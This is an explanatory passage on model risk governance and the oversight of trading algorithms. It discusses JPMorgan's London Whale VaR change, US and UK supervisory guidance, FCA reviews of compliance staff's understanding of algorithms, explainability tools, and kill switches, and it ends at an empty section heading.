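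Levin called the change manipulation, but Hagan had a reasonable argument for making it. He told the subcommittee that losses should have exceeded the bank's regulatory VaR on at least five days in a hundred, but had not done so once in the previous year. If a 95 percent VaR is accurate and days are independent, the chance of no breaches in 250 days is 0.95 to the power of 250, or about three in a million. The old model was therefore probably too cautious for the bank and the market that year.

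That was a reason to investigate the old model, but a weak reason to trust the new one during a limit breach. The previous year's results covered the whole bank, while the traders in London were building a different and much larger portfolio. The subcommittee compared the two models over time and found the old one much more accurate for the office. The emails show that managers wanted a lower number, but not that everyone involved believed it was false. The bank said it needed a model that complied with new capital rules. Whatever the motives, a good validator would have had enough reason to challenge the new model, because the people over the limit had commissioned it and it would bring them under the limit.

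#### Warnings that people dismissed

At the end of February, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, a model separate from VaR, estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion over a stressed year, an increase of more than 300 percent in under seven weeks. Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager in the office, called the result "garbage". The head of the bank's Quantitative Research group defended it, saying that the office had added $33 billion of credit derivatives over the same period.

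The eventual loss of $6.2 billion was very close to the model's estimate, and Weiland later testified that the figure had proved accurate. But one loss of that size neither proves nor disproves the model, which estimated a loss that should occur in only one year out of a hundred. The warning was useful because of the size of the increase and the explanation for it, which anyone could check against the trading records. Acting on the warning in early March would have prevented the very large trades of the second half of that month.

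The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Ina Drew, who ran the office, stopped the trading on 23 March. Metrick (2019), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, links this decision to the breach of another limit, on the portfolio's sensitivity to credit spreads. The positions kept losing money for months. In May the bank withdrew the new VaR model and restored the old one, and the reported VaR nearly doubled.

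#### What the validators lacked

The OCC later examined how JPMorgan approved models, and Levin quoted its findings. The bank was using 40 VaR models that its validators had disapproved. The investment office had used an earlier VaR model for several years without approval, because the developers never supplied the documents the Model Review Group requested. In other cases the group found significant deficiencies in a model and approved it anyway. The OCC concluded that the group lacked stature within the firm and could not provide effective challenge.

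Most of these failures reflect the validators' lack of authority. Validators who disapproved a model and then saw it used anyway had understood enough to object. But the group also failed to tell senior management that documents were missing, and the OCC judged that many of the people developing VaR models lacked adequate technical skill. Nothing in the findings suggests that the validators had become worse at their work.

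The bank's internal task force also found that some risk managers had not felt independent enough to challenge the business, and that the office's new chief risk officer was still learning the role, CFO reported. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a board committee recommended that directors receive regular reports on model approvals and serious limit breaches, and that the board's risk committee approve any hiring or firing of the chief risk officer. The bank also halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million. These reviews are detailed and unflattering, but a bank has reason to prefer an account that blames carelessness to one that blames dishonesty.

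### What the OCC's examiners saw and missed

Understaffing doesn't explain why the OCC was slow to see how serious the London Whale trades were. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale E* (Zeissler and Metrick, 2019) reports that the OCC had about 65 people stationed at the bank, five of them in London, and carried out roughly 60 examinations there each year. Its lead examiner still learned from news stories on 6 April 2012 how serious the trades were.

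The examiners had an earlier chance to look into the same portfolio in January 2011, when it pushed the office over its stress-test loss limit. The office stayed over the limit for seven weeks. The bank reported the breach and named the cause. The examiners asked for more detail, did not get it, and dropped the matter. They later described this as "one of our misses".

In early 2012 a good deal of information did not reach the OCC's examiners. The investment office began issuing its own management report in January and did not send it to the OCC. The OCC also did not receive the office's monthly checks on the traders' valuations for February and March, when traders were overstating the value of their positions. The profit reports it did receive had no separate line for the portfolio. On 27 January the office's finance chief told examiners that the office's risk-weighted assets would fall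 from $70 billion to $40 billion, which sounded reassuring. He did not mention that managers had approved a new trading strategy the day before, and he later testified that he had not known the traders' tactics.

An examiner can notice that a monthly report hasn't come without understanding credit derivatives. Not everything was hidden from the OCC, which acknowledged receiving daily notices as the office exceeded every one of its limits at some point in the quarter. According to Zeissler and Metrick, the agency apparently made no use of them. This was partly a failure of attention. Sixty-five people were each working through scheduled examinations lasting three to six weeks, and it may have been nobody's job to read the notices and call the bank the same morning.

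The bank bears much of the blame. It often renamed and reorganised its portfolios, and the examiners first saw this one named explicitly in a report dated 27 January 2012. Drew maintained that the changes had business reasons. Zeissler and Metrick also note that the OCC gets its funding from the banks it supervises, though they do not show that this affected the JPMorgan examiners.

### What the 2026 guidance kept and loosened

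Effective challenge stayed almost the same when SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, while other parts of the guidance changed more. The terms incentives, competence and influence in the 2011 version became independence, expertise and standing in SR 26-2.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which banks | No general size threshold | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
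| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model, its purpose and how often it changes |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| Spreadsheet arithmetic | No explicit exclusion | Outside the definition of a model |
| Falling short of the guidance | Examiners cited it in their criticisms | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

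SR 26-2 also leaves out generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI. It also withdrew the 2011 guidance and the agency's model risk handbook for examiners.

The agencies justify the revision by citing fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from banks and advances in modelling. They want banks to spend more effort on riskier models, and there is a good argument for this. For example, a bank might have 400 models and ten validators who each work 45 weeks a year. If a rule requires them to review every model annually, each model gets a little over one week, and the reviews can easily be shallow. If they instead spend six weeks on each of the 60 most important models, they still have 90 weeks to monitor the other 340.

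But the bank has to decide which 60 models are important. Under SR 26-2, it judges this by each model's purpose and the exposure that depends on it. UBS would have done badly at this in 2006, when its CDOs hardly appeared in its reports. Ranking models by exposure requires accurate exposure figures, and those often come from models too.

The JPMorgan case supports both sides on organisational structure. The bank had a separate Model Review Group, as SR 11-7 recommended, but being separate did not make anyone listen to it, which favours judging the quality of the review. However, risk managers in the investment office felt unable to challenge the business they worked alongside, which favours separation. A bank that now moves its validators closer to the trading desk could cite the new wording. An examiner would then have to show that the reviews had become less rigorous, which is much harder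 than checking whom the validators report to.

The sentence about supervisory criticism is a smaller concession than it sounds, because the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 under which examiners do not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance, and SR 26-2 cites those rules. Supervisors can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. At JPMorgan in 2012, the OCC found both that the bank fell short of the guidance and that its VaR model risk management was an unsafe and unsound practice.

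By then, though, the bank had lost $6 billion, and it is easier to call a practice unsafe after a loss. It is harder when a bank has weak validation but good profits. Examiners could once point to a published standard that such a bank was not meeting. Now they have to argue that the weakness is itself unsafe, and managers can reply that nothing has gone wrong. The main uncertainty about SR 26-2 is whether examiners will make that argument, and after only a few months of use it is too early to tell.

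The threshold matters less for the largest trading operations. The guidance still clearly covers banks the size of JPMorgan, which had $2.3 trillion in assets at the end of 2011. It may also cover smaller banks with unusually complex models. The OCC had already relaxed its position for community banks in 2025, when it clarified that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

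Levin, by contrast, concluded from the case that regulators should give banks less discretion over their models and promote standard ones. That would make it harder for a trading office to commission a more convenient VaR model. But a flaw in the standard model would affect every bank at once, and validators would have no rival model to compare it with.

### The British approach

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, published its own principles in May 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23, and they took effect a year later. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. The five principles cover the identification and ranking of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and the measures a bank takes when a model has known weaknesses.

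Two differences from SR 26-2 matter for trading. The PRA expects banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if these are not strictly models. A simple order-splitting program could therefore receive attention in London that the American definition does not require. The PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. That would have been useful at JPMorgan, where validators, developers and managers could each assume that someone else was responsible for the missing documents.

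SS1/23 is also guidance. A bank can assign a senior manager and rank its models, as it asks, without anyone getting better at finding spreadsheet errors. Its stronger wording reflects what British supervisors want, but is not enough to establish that British validators are better.

### Models that changed after approval

Even a thorough validation covers only the version of the model that the validator saw. Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, uses computer models to choose trades for its funds. In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against the firm over what happened to models after they went live.

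According to the SEC's order, Two Sigma employees had recognised by March 2019 that vulnerabilities in the firm's models could hurt clients' returns. Staff could alter settings in a database that the live models used, without anyone else approving the change. The firm did not deal with the problem until August 2023. By then one employee had made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, and the firm had made investments it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties and repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost out. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

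People at the firm knew about the weakness for more than four years and could have fixed it with fairly ordinary controls, by restricting who could change the settings, requiring a second person to approve each change, and comparing the live settings with the approved ones every day. An overseer can do the daily comparison without knowing how the model predicts prices, because any difference without a matching approval is a reason to ask questions.

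Two Sigma is not a bank, so neither version of the American guidance applied to it. The SEC instead relied on the general duties of investment advisers, including the duty to supervise employees. The order does not show how common such open access is at other firms.

### When staff were right to overrule the model

The pandemic provides evidence against leaving models alone, even though the cases so far might suggest doing so. Banks use models to estimate future losses on loans, and many of these models rely on the past relationship between unemployment and missed payments. In April 2020, US unemployment rose to nearly 15 percent, far outside the range of most of these models' data. At the same time, governments were sending money to households, and lenders were letting borrowers postpone payments.

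Suppose a bank has $10 billion of credit card loans, and its model adds half a percentage point to the annual loss rate for each extra percentage point of unemployment. If unemployment rises by ten points, the model adds $500 million to annual losses. A credit officer who knows that most of the newly unemployed are receiving generous benefits has good reason to lower that estimate. Banks made many such adjustments, usually called overlays or post-model adjustments. The PRA encouraged them in March 2020, when it told British banks to take account of government support and of how temporary the shock might be.

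Staff also had to correct models in the other direction. A customer on a payment holiday does not fall into arrears, so a model based on arrears would rate that customer as healthy even if he had lost his job. Staff added to the model's estimate in these cases because they knew why the data looked good.

The large wave of defaults did not come, and JPMorgan released $5.2 billion of its credit reserves in the first quarter of 2021 alone. The people who reduced the models' most extreme estimates were therefore right to adjust them downward, though in many cases they did not go far enough. The extra amounts banks set aside for customers on payment holidays look less necessary in hindsight, but they were a reasonable precaution when nobody knew how long the support would last.

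These overseers had advantages that JPMorgan's validators lacked. They had weeks to think, their regulators had publicly told them to use judgment, and everyone could see that conditions had changed. It is much harder to overrule a model in an ordinary month when the business likes the result.

The London office also wanted the power to adjust a model, and a bank under pressure could easily use a pandemic as an excuse to report lower losses. Banks can guard against this by testing adjustments like any other forecast. When a model relies heavily on expert judgment, the Federal Reserve recommends comparing that judgment with outcomes, and the same method works for overlays. A bank can record the model's figure, the adjusted figure and the reason for the change, then later check which figure was closer to the outcome. Some large British banks publish both figures in their annual reports. Several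 years of these records would show whether the staff's adjustments make the forecasts more accurate or only make the results look better.

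## How well compliance and risk staff understand the algorithms

The bankers who overruled their loan models in 2020 could explain what the models had missed. A compliance officer who wants to object to a trading algorithm similarly needs to know what it is for and what might make it go wrong. Since January 2018, the law in Britain and the European Union has required investment firms to employ compliance and risk staff who know these things. Some firms do, but reviews and interviews have also found staff who understand the rules on algorithmic trading much better than the algorithms themselves.

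### What the law asks staff to know

RTS 6, an EU technical standard that the UK kept after leaving the EU, sets out how investment firms must organise and control algorithmic trading. Article 2 requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate, and to stay in continuous contact with people who know them in detail. Compliance staff must also have access to the kill switch, a function that cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops its algorithms, or be in contact with someone who does.

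Article 3 requires a firm to employ enough people with sufficient technical knowledge of its algorithms, how to test and monitor them, its trading strategies and its legal obligations. The firm must specify the skills they need, keep those skills up to date through training and evaluate them regularly. Risk and compliance staff need sufficient knowledge of algorithmic trading and strategies, and enough skill to follow up automatic alerts. They also need the authority to challenge the people responsible for an algorithm when its trading disrupts the market or raises suspicions of abuse.

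On paper, this covers most of what an overseer needs, including standing. But these articles do not define "general" or "sufficient". A compliance officer who knows only that a program "buys and sells futures to earn a small margin" could claim a general understanding. A more useful standard, which would not require reading code, would be whether the officer can say without calling a developer what makes the program trade faster and what it does if its price data stop arriving.

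Article 2 lets compliance staff get the rest of their knowledge from the experts. This is reasonable, since few firms could afford a second set of developers just to check the first. But it also means that compliance officers often rely on the person who built an algorithm to tell them whether it is safe.

### Reading an algorithm inventory

If a firm keeps a proper inventory of its algorithms, a compliance officer can learn a good deal about them without asking anyone. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, said in *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) that an inventory should record each algorithm's objective, development, testing, owner, users and risk controls. Good inventories also break a strategy into its components and describe how it should behave. The FCA found only generic descriptions in poor ones.

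An invented entry for a program that sells clients' shares in small pieces shows how much the reader has to bring to it.

| Field | Entry | What the reader needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | Sell at 10 percent of market volume | Volume often jumps when prices collapse, so the program would then sell faster |
| Components | Order splitter, and a volume feed shared with two other programs | A fault in the feed would affect all three programs at once |
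| Approved users | Four named traders | Whether all four still work on the desk |
| Largest order | £2 million | The usual order is £20,000, so this limit stops only errors of more than a hundredfold |
| Last material change | March | What the firm counts as material, and whether anyone has changed a setting since |

An entry like the first row would have accurately described the selling program in the Flash Crash, and a reader who didn't know how volume behaves in a panic would have seen nothing wrong with it. The fourth row requires a figure that may not be in the inventory. A firm can therefore have a complete inventory that its compliance department reads every quarter without anyone noticing the problem.

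### What the FCA found in 2018 and 2025

The 2018 document drew on several reviews of trading firms, investment banks and investment managers, mostly carried out before RTS 6 took effect. In one, the FCA interviewed traders, researchers and software developers, and met risk and compliance staff. It found that the quality of challenge from compliance staff varied considerably.

Compliance teams' weaknesses seem to have varied with firm size. At most of the smaller firms that specialised in algorithmic trading, compliance staff were involved in developing and launching an algorithm from start to finish, but did not necessarily know enough to ask the right questions. At larger, more complex firms, compliance staff were not always fully involved, although those with a dedicated electronic trading team generally did better. Training would therefore help the small firms more than a large firm whose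 compliance officer first sees an algorithm when asked to approve it.

The better risk managers knew how each strategy should behave and helped to set its limits. At some smaller firms, the risk manager had a second role, which made it hard to show that risk management was independent. The FCA also found that some senior managers did not know enough about their firm's algorithms, particularly at firms that did not specialise in algorithmic trading.

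Seven years later, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment against RTS 6, its validation report and the supporting documents. It checked whether the firm had covered every part of the standard and whether the evidence supported its conclusions. It then requested more data on specific areas and met the firms.

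At some of the ten firms, compliance staff had very strong technical knowledge and challenged the trading side effectively. The most convincing example comes from the launch of new algorithms, when compliance staff at some firms talked to the developers and often questioned them hard about what the algorithm did and how it would behave in the market.

At other firms, compliance staff had weaker technical knowledge, and the FCA concluded that this limited their ability to challenge trading behaviour. Some compliance departments were less involved in the main algorithmic trading processes, and some firms relied more on their risk managers for oversight. In some cases, compliance staff had little oversight of the automatic limits on orders and a poor understanding of how they worked. Those limits are much simpler than the algorithms, so not understanding them is a more basic gap than being unable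 to follow a trading strategy.

Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, and the FCA gave compliance training and IT outsourcing as examples. Both affect how much a firm's staff know. Under Article 4, a firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must have sufficient knowledge of it. But some firms that used vendors' algorithms had a poor technical understanding of how the vendor had developed them, and firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor to test them in simulated markets. Even a vendor that simulates a crash well may know little about how the client will use the algorithm or what other algorithms the client will run beside it.

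Some of the trouble came more from a lack of time than a lack of knowledge. At some firms, a few people had to investigate many alerts about possible market abuse. Even an expert with that workload would eventually start closing alerts quickly.

The FCA found that since 2018 self-assessments had improved, governance had matured, and most firms understood the requirements better. In 2018 firms had struggled to say which changes to an algorithm were material and so required new tests. By 2025 most firms in the review had a clear definition of a material change, and some went back to look for changes that staff had wrongly treated as minor. Most also had complete inventories of their algorithms, though some did not list who could operate each one.

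It is harder to tell whether compliance staff understood the algorithms any better. The earlier reviews included banks and investment managers, while the later one covered only specialist trading firms, which one would expect to know more. The clearest improvements were also in documents that firms had barely begun to write in 2018. The FCA does not report asking anyone to explain an algorithm or find a fault planted in one. It also doesn't say how many firms each finding applies to, so "some firms" could mean two of the ten or five.

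After the review, the FCA gave every firm individual feedback and, where it thought this appropriate, asked for an attestation, which is a firm's formal confirmation that it has done, or will do, what the regulator wants. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, shows that it used attestations with two firms. The FCA also said that it had made no further data requests since completing the review. It replied only a month after the review's publication, so this is little evidence of how closely it followed up later.

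### What compliance officers say about themselves

Compliance officers may be franker with a researcher who promises anonymity than with a regulator. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* (Culley, 2023) reports on 19 interviews from spring and summer 2021. Thirteen interviewees were senior people at investment firms, three were regulators, and three were specialists in trade surveillance or algorithmic trading.

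One senior compliance officer seemed unconvinced that his firm complied with Article 2. He described knowledge of the algorithms as "siloed" and thought very few people outside the trading desk and the developers could explain even in basic terms what each one did. Several firms had tried to fix this with an inventory of their algorithms, but interviewees found this only partly worked. Even an entry in plain language takes some knowledge to follow, and one interviewee suspected that people sometimes took the entries for granted.

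Another compliance officer, who had held senior roles at several firms before and after 2018, criticised the arrangement in Article 2 more directly. He said that most compliance people have no background in algorithmic trading, so they rely on what the programmer tells them and provide no independent check. Some people outside compliance agreed, and one said that traders would "pull the wool over the eyes of compliance people". A manager at another firm questioned how closely the firm should want surveillance staff involved in its trading. Training would not remove that obstacle.

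A trade surveillance expert who had worked on algorithmic compliance for much of his career admitted, "I can't read code." He thought this limited how far he could vouch for an algorithm's conduct, and he was glad that more people were entering the industry with experience of the programming language Python.

Being able to read code matters more for some tasks than others. Someone who can't read it can still ask to have the program run on market data from 6 May 2010 and look at the orders it produces. They would find it harder to confirm that the developers had tested the version they planned to launch, or to find a rule that applies only in circumstances nobody thought to test. Finding such rules is one of the main reasons to read code, and it may justify having one person in the department who can.

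The officer who complained about relying on programmers wanted to recruit monitors from the trading and programming floors, choosing people who understood the work but might not succeed as traders. This would address the knowledge problem fairly directly, but former traders might go easy on old colleagues, and traders might not listen to someone they remember as having failed at their job. A firm could reduce the second risk by paying monitors well and recruiting some of its successful traders too.

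The same officer favoured exams for people who monitor algorithms. The FCA requires exams for some work with retail clients, such as giving investment advice, but not for wholesale trading. Culley recommends compulsory qualifications for key staff. An exam could confirm that someone knows why selling in proportion to volume is dangerous, which would be an improvement at some firms. But it couldn't test knowledge of a firm's own programs, which change all the time.

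Many investment firms rely on vendors because they cannot afford to build their own systems. One manager argued that it is more efficient for a vendor to make a regulatory change once than for a hundred clients each to make it. But Culley found that cost pressures may lead smaller firms to depend too much on vendors' expertise, and Nathan Coombs had earlier found small German firms that openly broke the rules because they did not understand algorithms built by others. Culley proposes regulating vendors directly, since they have the expertise. Vendors would then test algorithms with data pooled from their clients and run practice shutdowns across the market. He accepts that this would not suit firms that build their own algorithms.

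Participants said little about kill switches. Many said or implied that their firms had one, while one manager said his firm had no kill switch as such because it did not trade on its own account. Nobody mentioned who had access to it. Culley thought this might suggest that neither the participants nor their firms had ever needed to use one, even in a test, though he added that they may have been reluctant to discuss it. An inference from what participants did not say is weak evidence about how often firms use kill switches. The interviews also don't show whether the compliance staff who must have access to the switch, or to someone who can use it, have ever practised using it.

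Culley found his interviewees through his own professional network, and some people he invited declined because they thought they did not know enough. Those who accepted therefore probably knew more about algorithms than the average person in their position, which makes their admissions more worrying. But many of the strongest statements come from one or two people, and he does not say how many of the others would agree. Five of the eight firms were brokerages dealing mainly with wholesale clients, one was a retail brokerage, and only two traded for a fund or for themselves.

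The 2025 review, by contrast, looked only at firms trading their own money. Although the two studies used different methods and covered mostly different kinds of firm, both found a good understanding of RTS 6 but a patchy understanding of the algorithms. That agreement is the best evidence that the problem is fairly widespread. Neither study shows that compliance staff lost an understanding of algorithms they once had. Culley's interviewees mostly describe people who never had the background, and an industry that was slowly hiring some who did.

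### When the builders do not fully understand the model

*The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) describes an older kind of algorithmic trading, in which traders and software developers turned the traders' strategy into code. The people who built these algorithms could at least explain them, because people had defined every rule. A machine-learned model gets its rules from data. Developers choose the inputs, the general form of the model and what it should predict, such as the price change over the next minute. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions fit past data well.

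A person can't learn how a neural network trades just by reading the code that runs it. Take a small network with 50 inputs, two layers of 100 units each and one output. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a separate parameter, sums the results and adds one more parameter. The first layer therefore has 50 × 100 + 100 = 5,100 parameters, the second has 100 × 100 + 100 = 10,100, and the output has 101, which makes 15,301 in total. The code may be clear and only a few dozen lines long, but a reader won't find a line that tells the model to sell when volume rises and prices fall, even if it always does, because that behaviour depends on thousands of parameters together.

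The new recruits who can read Python would have the same difficulty with this network as the surveillance expert who can't. They could usefully check that the code was correct and that the training data contained no obvious errors. To find out how the model trades, they would have to feed it different market conditions and watch what it does.

Hansen and Borch draw on 182 interviews across the finance industry from late 2017 to late 2020, including 45 with people who used machine learning for investment, trading or risk management. They write that firms adopt machine learning to reduce their uncertainty about markets but gain a new uncertainty about the model, because even specialists can't fully explain how a complex neural network reaches its predictions. They call this "critical model uncertainty".

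Borch (2022), in *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*, used 213 interviews to compare human-written and machine-learned systems. He found that some learned systems gave people little insight into how or why the systems' trading rules arise, and that the resulting risks are a particular concern when markets change dramatically. He also treats this as a problem of delegation, because a firm can question a trader who acts for it but cannot ask a learned model for its reasons. The interviews in these studies probably overlap, because Borch's team did much of its fieldwork in the same years, so the studies are not two independent confirmations.

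Some models are also much easier to understand than others. Someone who knows basic statistics can read a learned model that multiplies each of five inputs by a number and adds up the results. A firm can use machine learning only to predict prices and have people write the rules that turn those predictions into orders. A compliance officer could then read the rules on order size and timing, even if the predictions were hard to explain.

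Articles 2 and 3 of RTS 6 still call for a minimum level of understanding, as Culley notes, citing a 2023 study by the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM), the Dutch markets regulator, of how Dutch trading firms use machine learning. Opaque models make that level harder to reach. Under Article 2, compliance staff make up for their limited knowledge by talking to experts, but the experts can only partly explain a complex neural network.

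### What explanation tools can show

Firms try to fill this gap in understanding with feature-attribution tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. LIME, one of the best known, makes many small changes to the inputs of a single decision, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. That model approximates the algorithm well only in similar situations, so an explanation of a trade made on a calm afternoon may not hold in a crash.

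Another popular tool, SHAP, divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a model predicts price changes from two inputs, recent price momentum and the imbalance between buy and sell orders. It predicts no change when both are normal, a rise of 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent) when only one is high, and a rise of 10 when both are high.

To explain the prediction of 10, SHAP adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages each input's effect. Momentum contributes 2 if it comes first and 10 − 2 = 8 if second, so its average is 5. Imbalance also averages 5. The division is fair, and a risk manager can see from it that the model relied equally on both inputs.

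A second model might instead add 5 basis points for each high input. It also predicts 10 when both are high, and SHAP again gives 5 to each. But if momentum returns to normal in the next minute, the first model's prediction drops to 2 and the second's only to 5. The standard SHAP explanation doesn't show this difference, but the risk manager could find it by asking the developers to run both models with one input changed, or by using a version of SHAP that measures how inputs interact.

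Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026), in *The end of theory?*, asked people who work with AI in finance how well explainability tools serve them. They held 22 interviews and informal conversations with people in investment, commercial banking, credit, central banking and financial analysis, and observed industry events for 75 hours. Several interviewees said they had used the tools to deal with explainability effectively. Svetlova and Arnoldi disagree, because the tools reveal correlations but don't establish causes.

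In one interviewee's example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that "length of employment" was a factor, leaving him to guess whether he had been in his job too long or not long enough. This is partly the bank's fault, since SHAP can show whether an input raised or lowered the score in a particular case, though not why that input should predict default or whether the relationship will last.

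The second limitation is more serious for trading. Suppose a model buys a company's shares whenever a certain foreign currency rises, because the two moved together throughout the training data. SHAP will correctly show that the currency drove the purchase. But if the company has since sold its business in that country, the connection no longer exists and the model will lose money. An overseer has to know something about the company to see that the trade is a mistake.

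The interviewees who were satisfied with explanation tools may well have been right about their own work. A developer can use SHAP to find out in minutes whether a model relies on a faulty data feed. The disagreement is largely about what an explanation is for. Attribution tools are good at exposing errors in a model that someone already understands fairly well, but much less good at helping a newcomer understand it.

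People can also read too much into the algorithms. Svetlova and Arnoldi heard that finance professionals sometimes invent an economic story to make an unexplained correlation look sensible. A compliance officer who asks for an explanation could receive one of these stories in good faith. He could test it by asking what it implies about cases nobody has looked at yet, then checking a few.

Compliance staff may have trouble finding the right expert to ask. At one investment bank, the AI developers worked in a separate unit from the mathematicians who built its traditional financial models, and the two groups had little direct communication. A developer at a large investment bank said he knew no financial models because he was a computer scientist. A compliance officer in continuous contact with him would learn how the program worked, but would have to ask someone else whether its trades made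 sense.

Svetlova and Arnoldi expect this separation to grow, with experts concentrating on data and accuracy and paying less attention to financial theory. But they also found one bank that gave up trying to build AI that made credit decisions and returned to written rules, and other practitioners who started from established theories and used AI only to group the factors those theories suggested. The study drew on too few interviews, across too wide a range of businesses, to show which approach is more common, and it covers the people who build or use these systems more than the compliance staff who check them.

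### How much firms say they understand

In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 34 percent of UK financial firms said they completely understood the AI they used and 46 percent said they understood it only partially. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models. Reliance on vendors therefore reduced understanding in finance generally, as it did at the trading firms the FCA reviewed.

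Firms rated 62 percent of the uses as low importance and 16 percent as high importance, and only 2 percent made decisions entirely autonomously. Partial understanding is not much of a concern when the use is minor, such as sorting customer emails.

The fourth survey in the series, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October 2026. By then 86 percent of firms had adopted AI, up from about 75 percent in 2024, but they still made only limited use of it for autonomous trading and execution, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. More than half of the systems that firms considered most important included AI from outside suppliers, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The use of outside suppliers'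 AI, the main cause of partial understanding in 2024, was therefore still common two years later.

These figures are a rough guide at best. They cover finance as a whole, not just trading firms. The 2026 survey was voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), and firms with well-run AI programmes may have been more willing to answer. Firms also rated their own understanding, so one with excellent engineers might answer "partial" because they know how much about a neural network remains unexplained, while a less expert firm relying on the vendor's documentation might answer "complete".

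### Whether a general understanding is enough

There is a good argument that compliance staff don't need to understand these models in depth. Passengers rely on aircraft that few of them could explain, because others have tested the aircraft and set limits on how pilots fly them. A trading firm can likewise launch an algorithm with very small orders, watch it closely and block any order above a set size. If those measures work, it matters less whether compliance staff can explain the strategy.

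The evidence partly supports this view. In 2025 the FCA found that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, the automatic limits that block or flag an order before it reaches the market. It also found that firms launched algorithms slowly and in stages, often with small pilot trades. None of Culley's interviewees could recall an incident caused by a failure of pre-launch checks, and they knew of no major algorithmic accident during the volatile markets of the early pandemic. Culley thought luck might also explain this.

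Some useful checks require only modest technical knowledge. Many financial datasets contain only a few hundred relevant observations, as one of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees pointed out, so a useless model can easily look good. Suppose a developer presents a model that predicted the market's direction correctly on 212 of 400 days, or 53 percent. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in eight. If the developer tried 20 unrelated and useless versions, there is about a 93 percent chance that at least one would get 212 or more days right. A compliance officer who asks how many versions the developer tried, and what happened to the others, can therefore expose a weak model without knowing how it works.

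Staff can also check whether the market still resembles the training data. A common measure is the population stability index, which sorts the data into groups and sums (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e) across them, where e is a group's share of the training data and a is its share of recent data. Suppose half the training days were calm and half were volatile, but only 20 percent of recent days have been calm. The index is −0.3 × ln(0.4) + 0.3 × ln(1.6), or about 0.42. Many analysts treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift, so the risk manager would have grounds to ask for new tests or lower limits. But one of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees warned that models can drift so quickly that people struggle to step in early enough.

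Limits are much less useful against an algorithm that does something improper on a small scale. A machine-learning model might learn to do something like spoofing, profiting when other traders react to its orders before it cancels them. Each order could be well within every limit, and the pilot trades would look profitable. To recognise this as possible market manipulation, someone has to ask why the model cancels so often and be able to judge the answer. The FCA found that some firms left such questions mainly to surveillance after the trade, when they should also have considered them during testing.

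The people who set the limits also need to understand the algorithm's normal behaviour. In 2018 the FCA criticised firms that applied the same broad limits to many clients or strategies, often set far above normal trading levels. Culley suspected that generous limits might explain why his interviewees said so little about them, but acknowledged that he was speculating. Traders don't complain about a limit that never blocks anything, but such a limit may also fail to stop an accident.

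A general understanding is therefore probably enough for many compliance officers at a firm with well-chosen limits, careful testing and a few independent people who know the algorithms in depth. It's much riskier at a small firm that buys its algorithms from a vendor, leaves the vendor to test them and has one compliance officer who also handles customer complaints. Even at specialist trading firms, the FCA found compliance staff with a weak understanding of the limits themselves.

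## Stopping an algorithm while it is trading

The order limits that some compliance staff understood poorly are the first of several defences against a faulty algorithm. If bad orders get past them, somebody has to notice the problem and stop the algorithm by hand. In three well-documented incidents, that took roughly 45, 14 and 30 minutes.

### Where a person can still decide

The first defence is pre-trade controls, which include hard blocks that a trader cannot override and soft blocks that produce a warning the trader can dismiss. Once orders are in the market, monitoring software looks for unusual activity and alerts staff, who have to work out whether the alert matters and tell someone with the authority to act. The last defence is the kill switch.

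| Stage | What happens | What a person can still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before trading | Staff set the limits and choose who may stop the algorithm | Almost everything, with days or weeks to think |
| Pre-trade control | Software blocks or flags each order | Nothing at a hard block; whether to proceed at a soft one |
| Alert | Software reports unusual activity | Whether the problem is real |
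| Escalation | The monitor contacts a trader, engineer or manager | Whether to stop, investigate or carry on |
| Kill switch | Software cancels the outstanding orders | What to do with the positions, and when to restart |

A kill switch can't reverse completed trades. Suppose an algorithm has bought shares in New York and is about to sell matching futures in Chicago. If someone presses the switch between the two trades, the firm still holds shares it never meant to keep. Whoever presses the switch therefore needs a plan for the position as well as permission to stop the orders.

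### What the rules require

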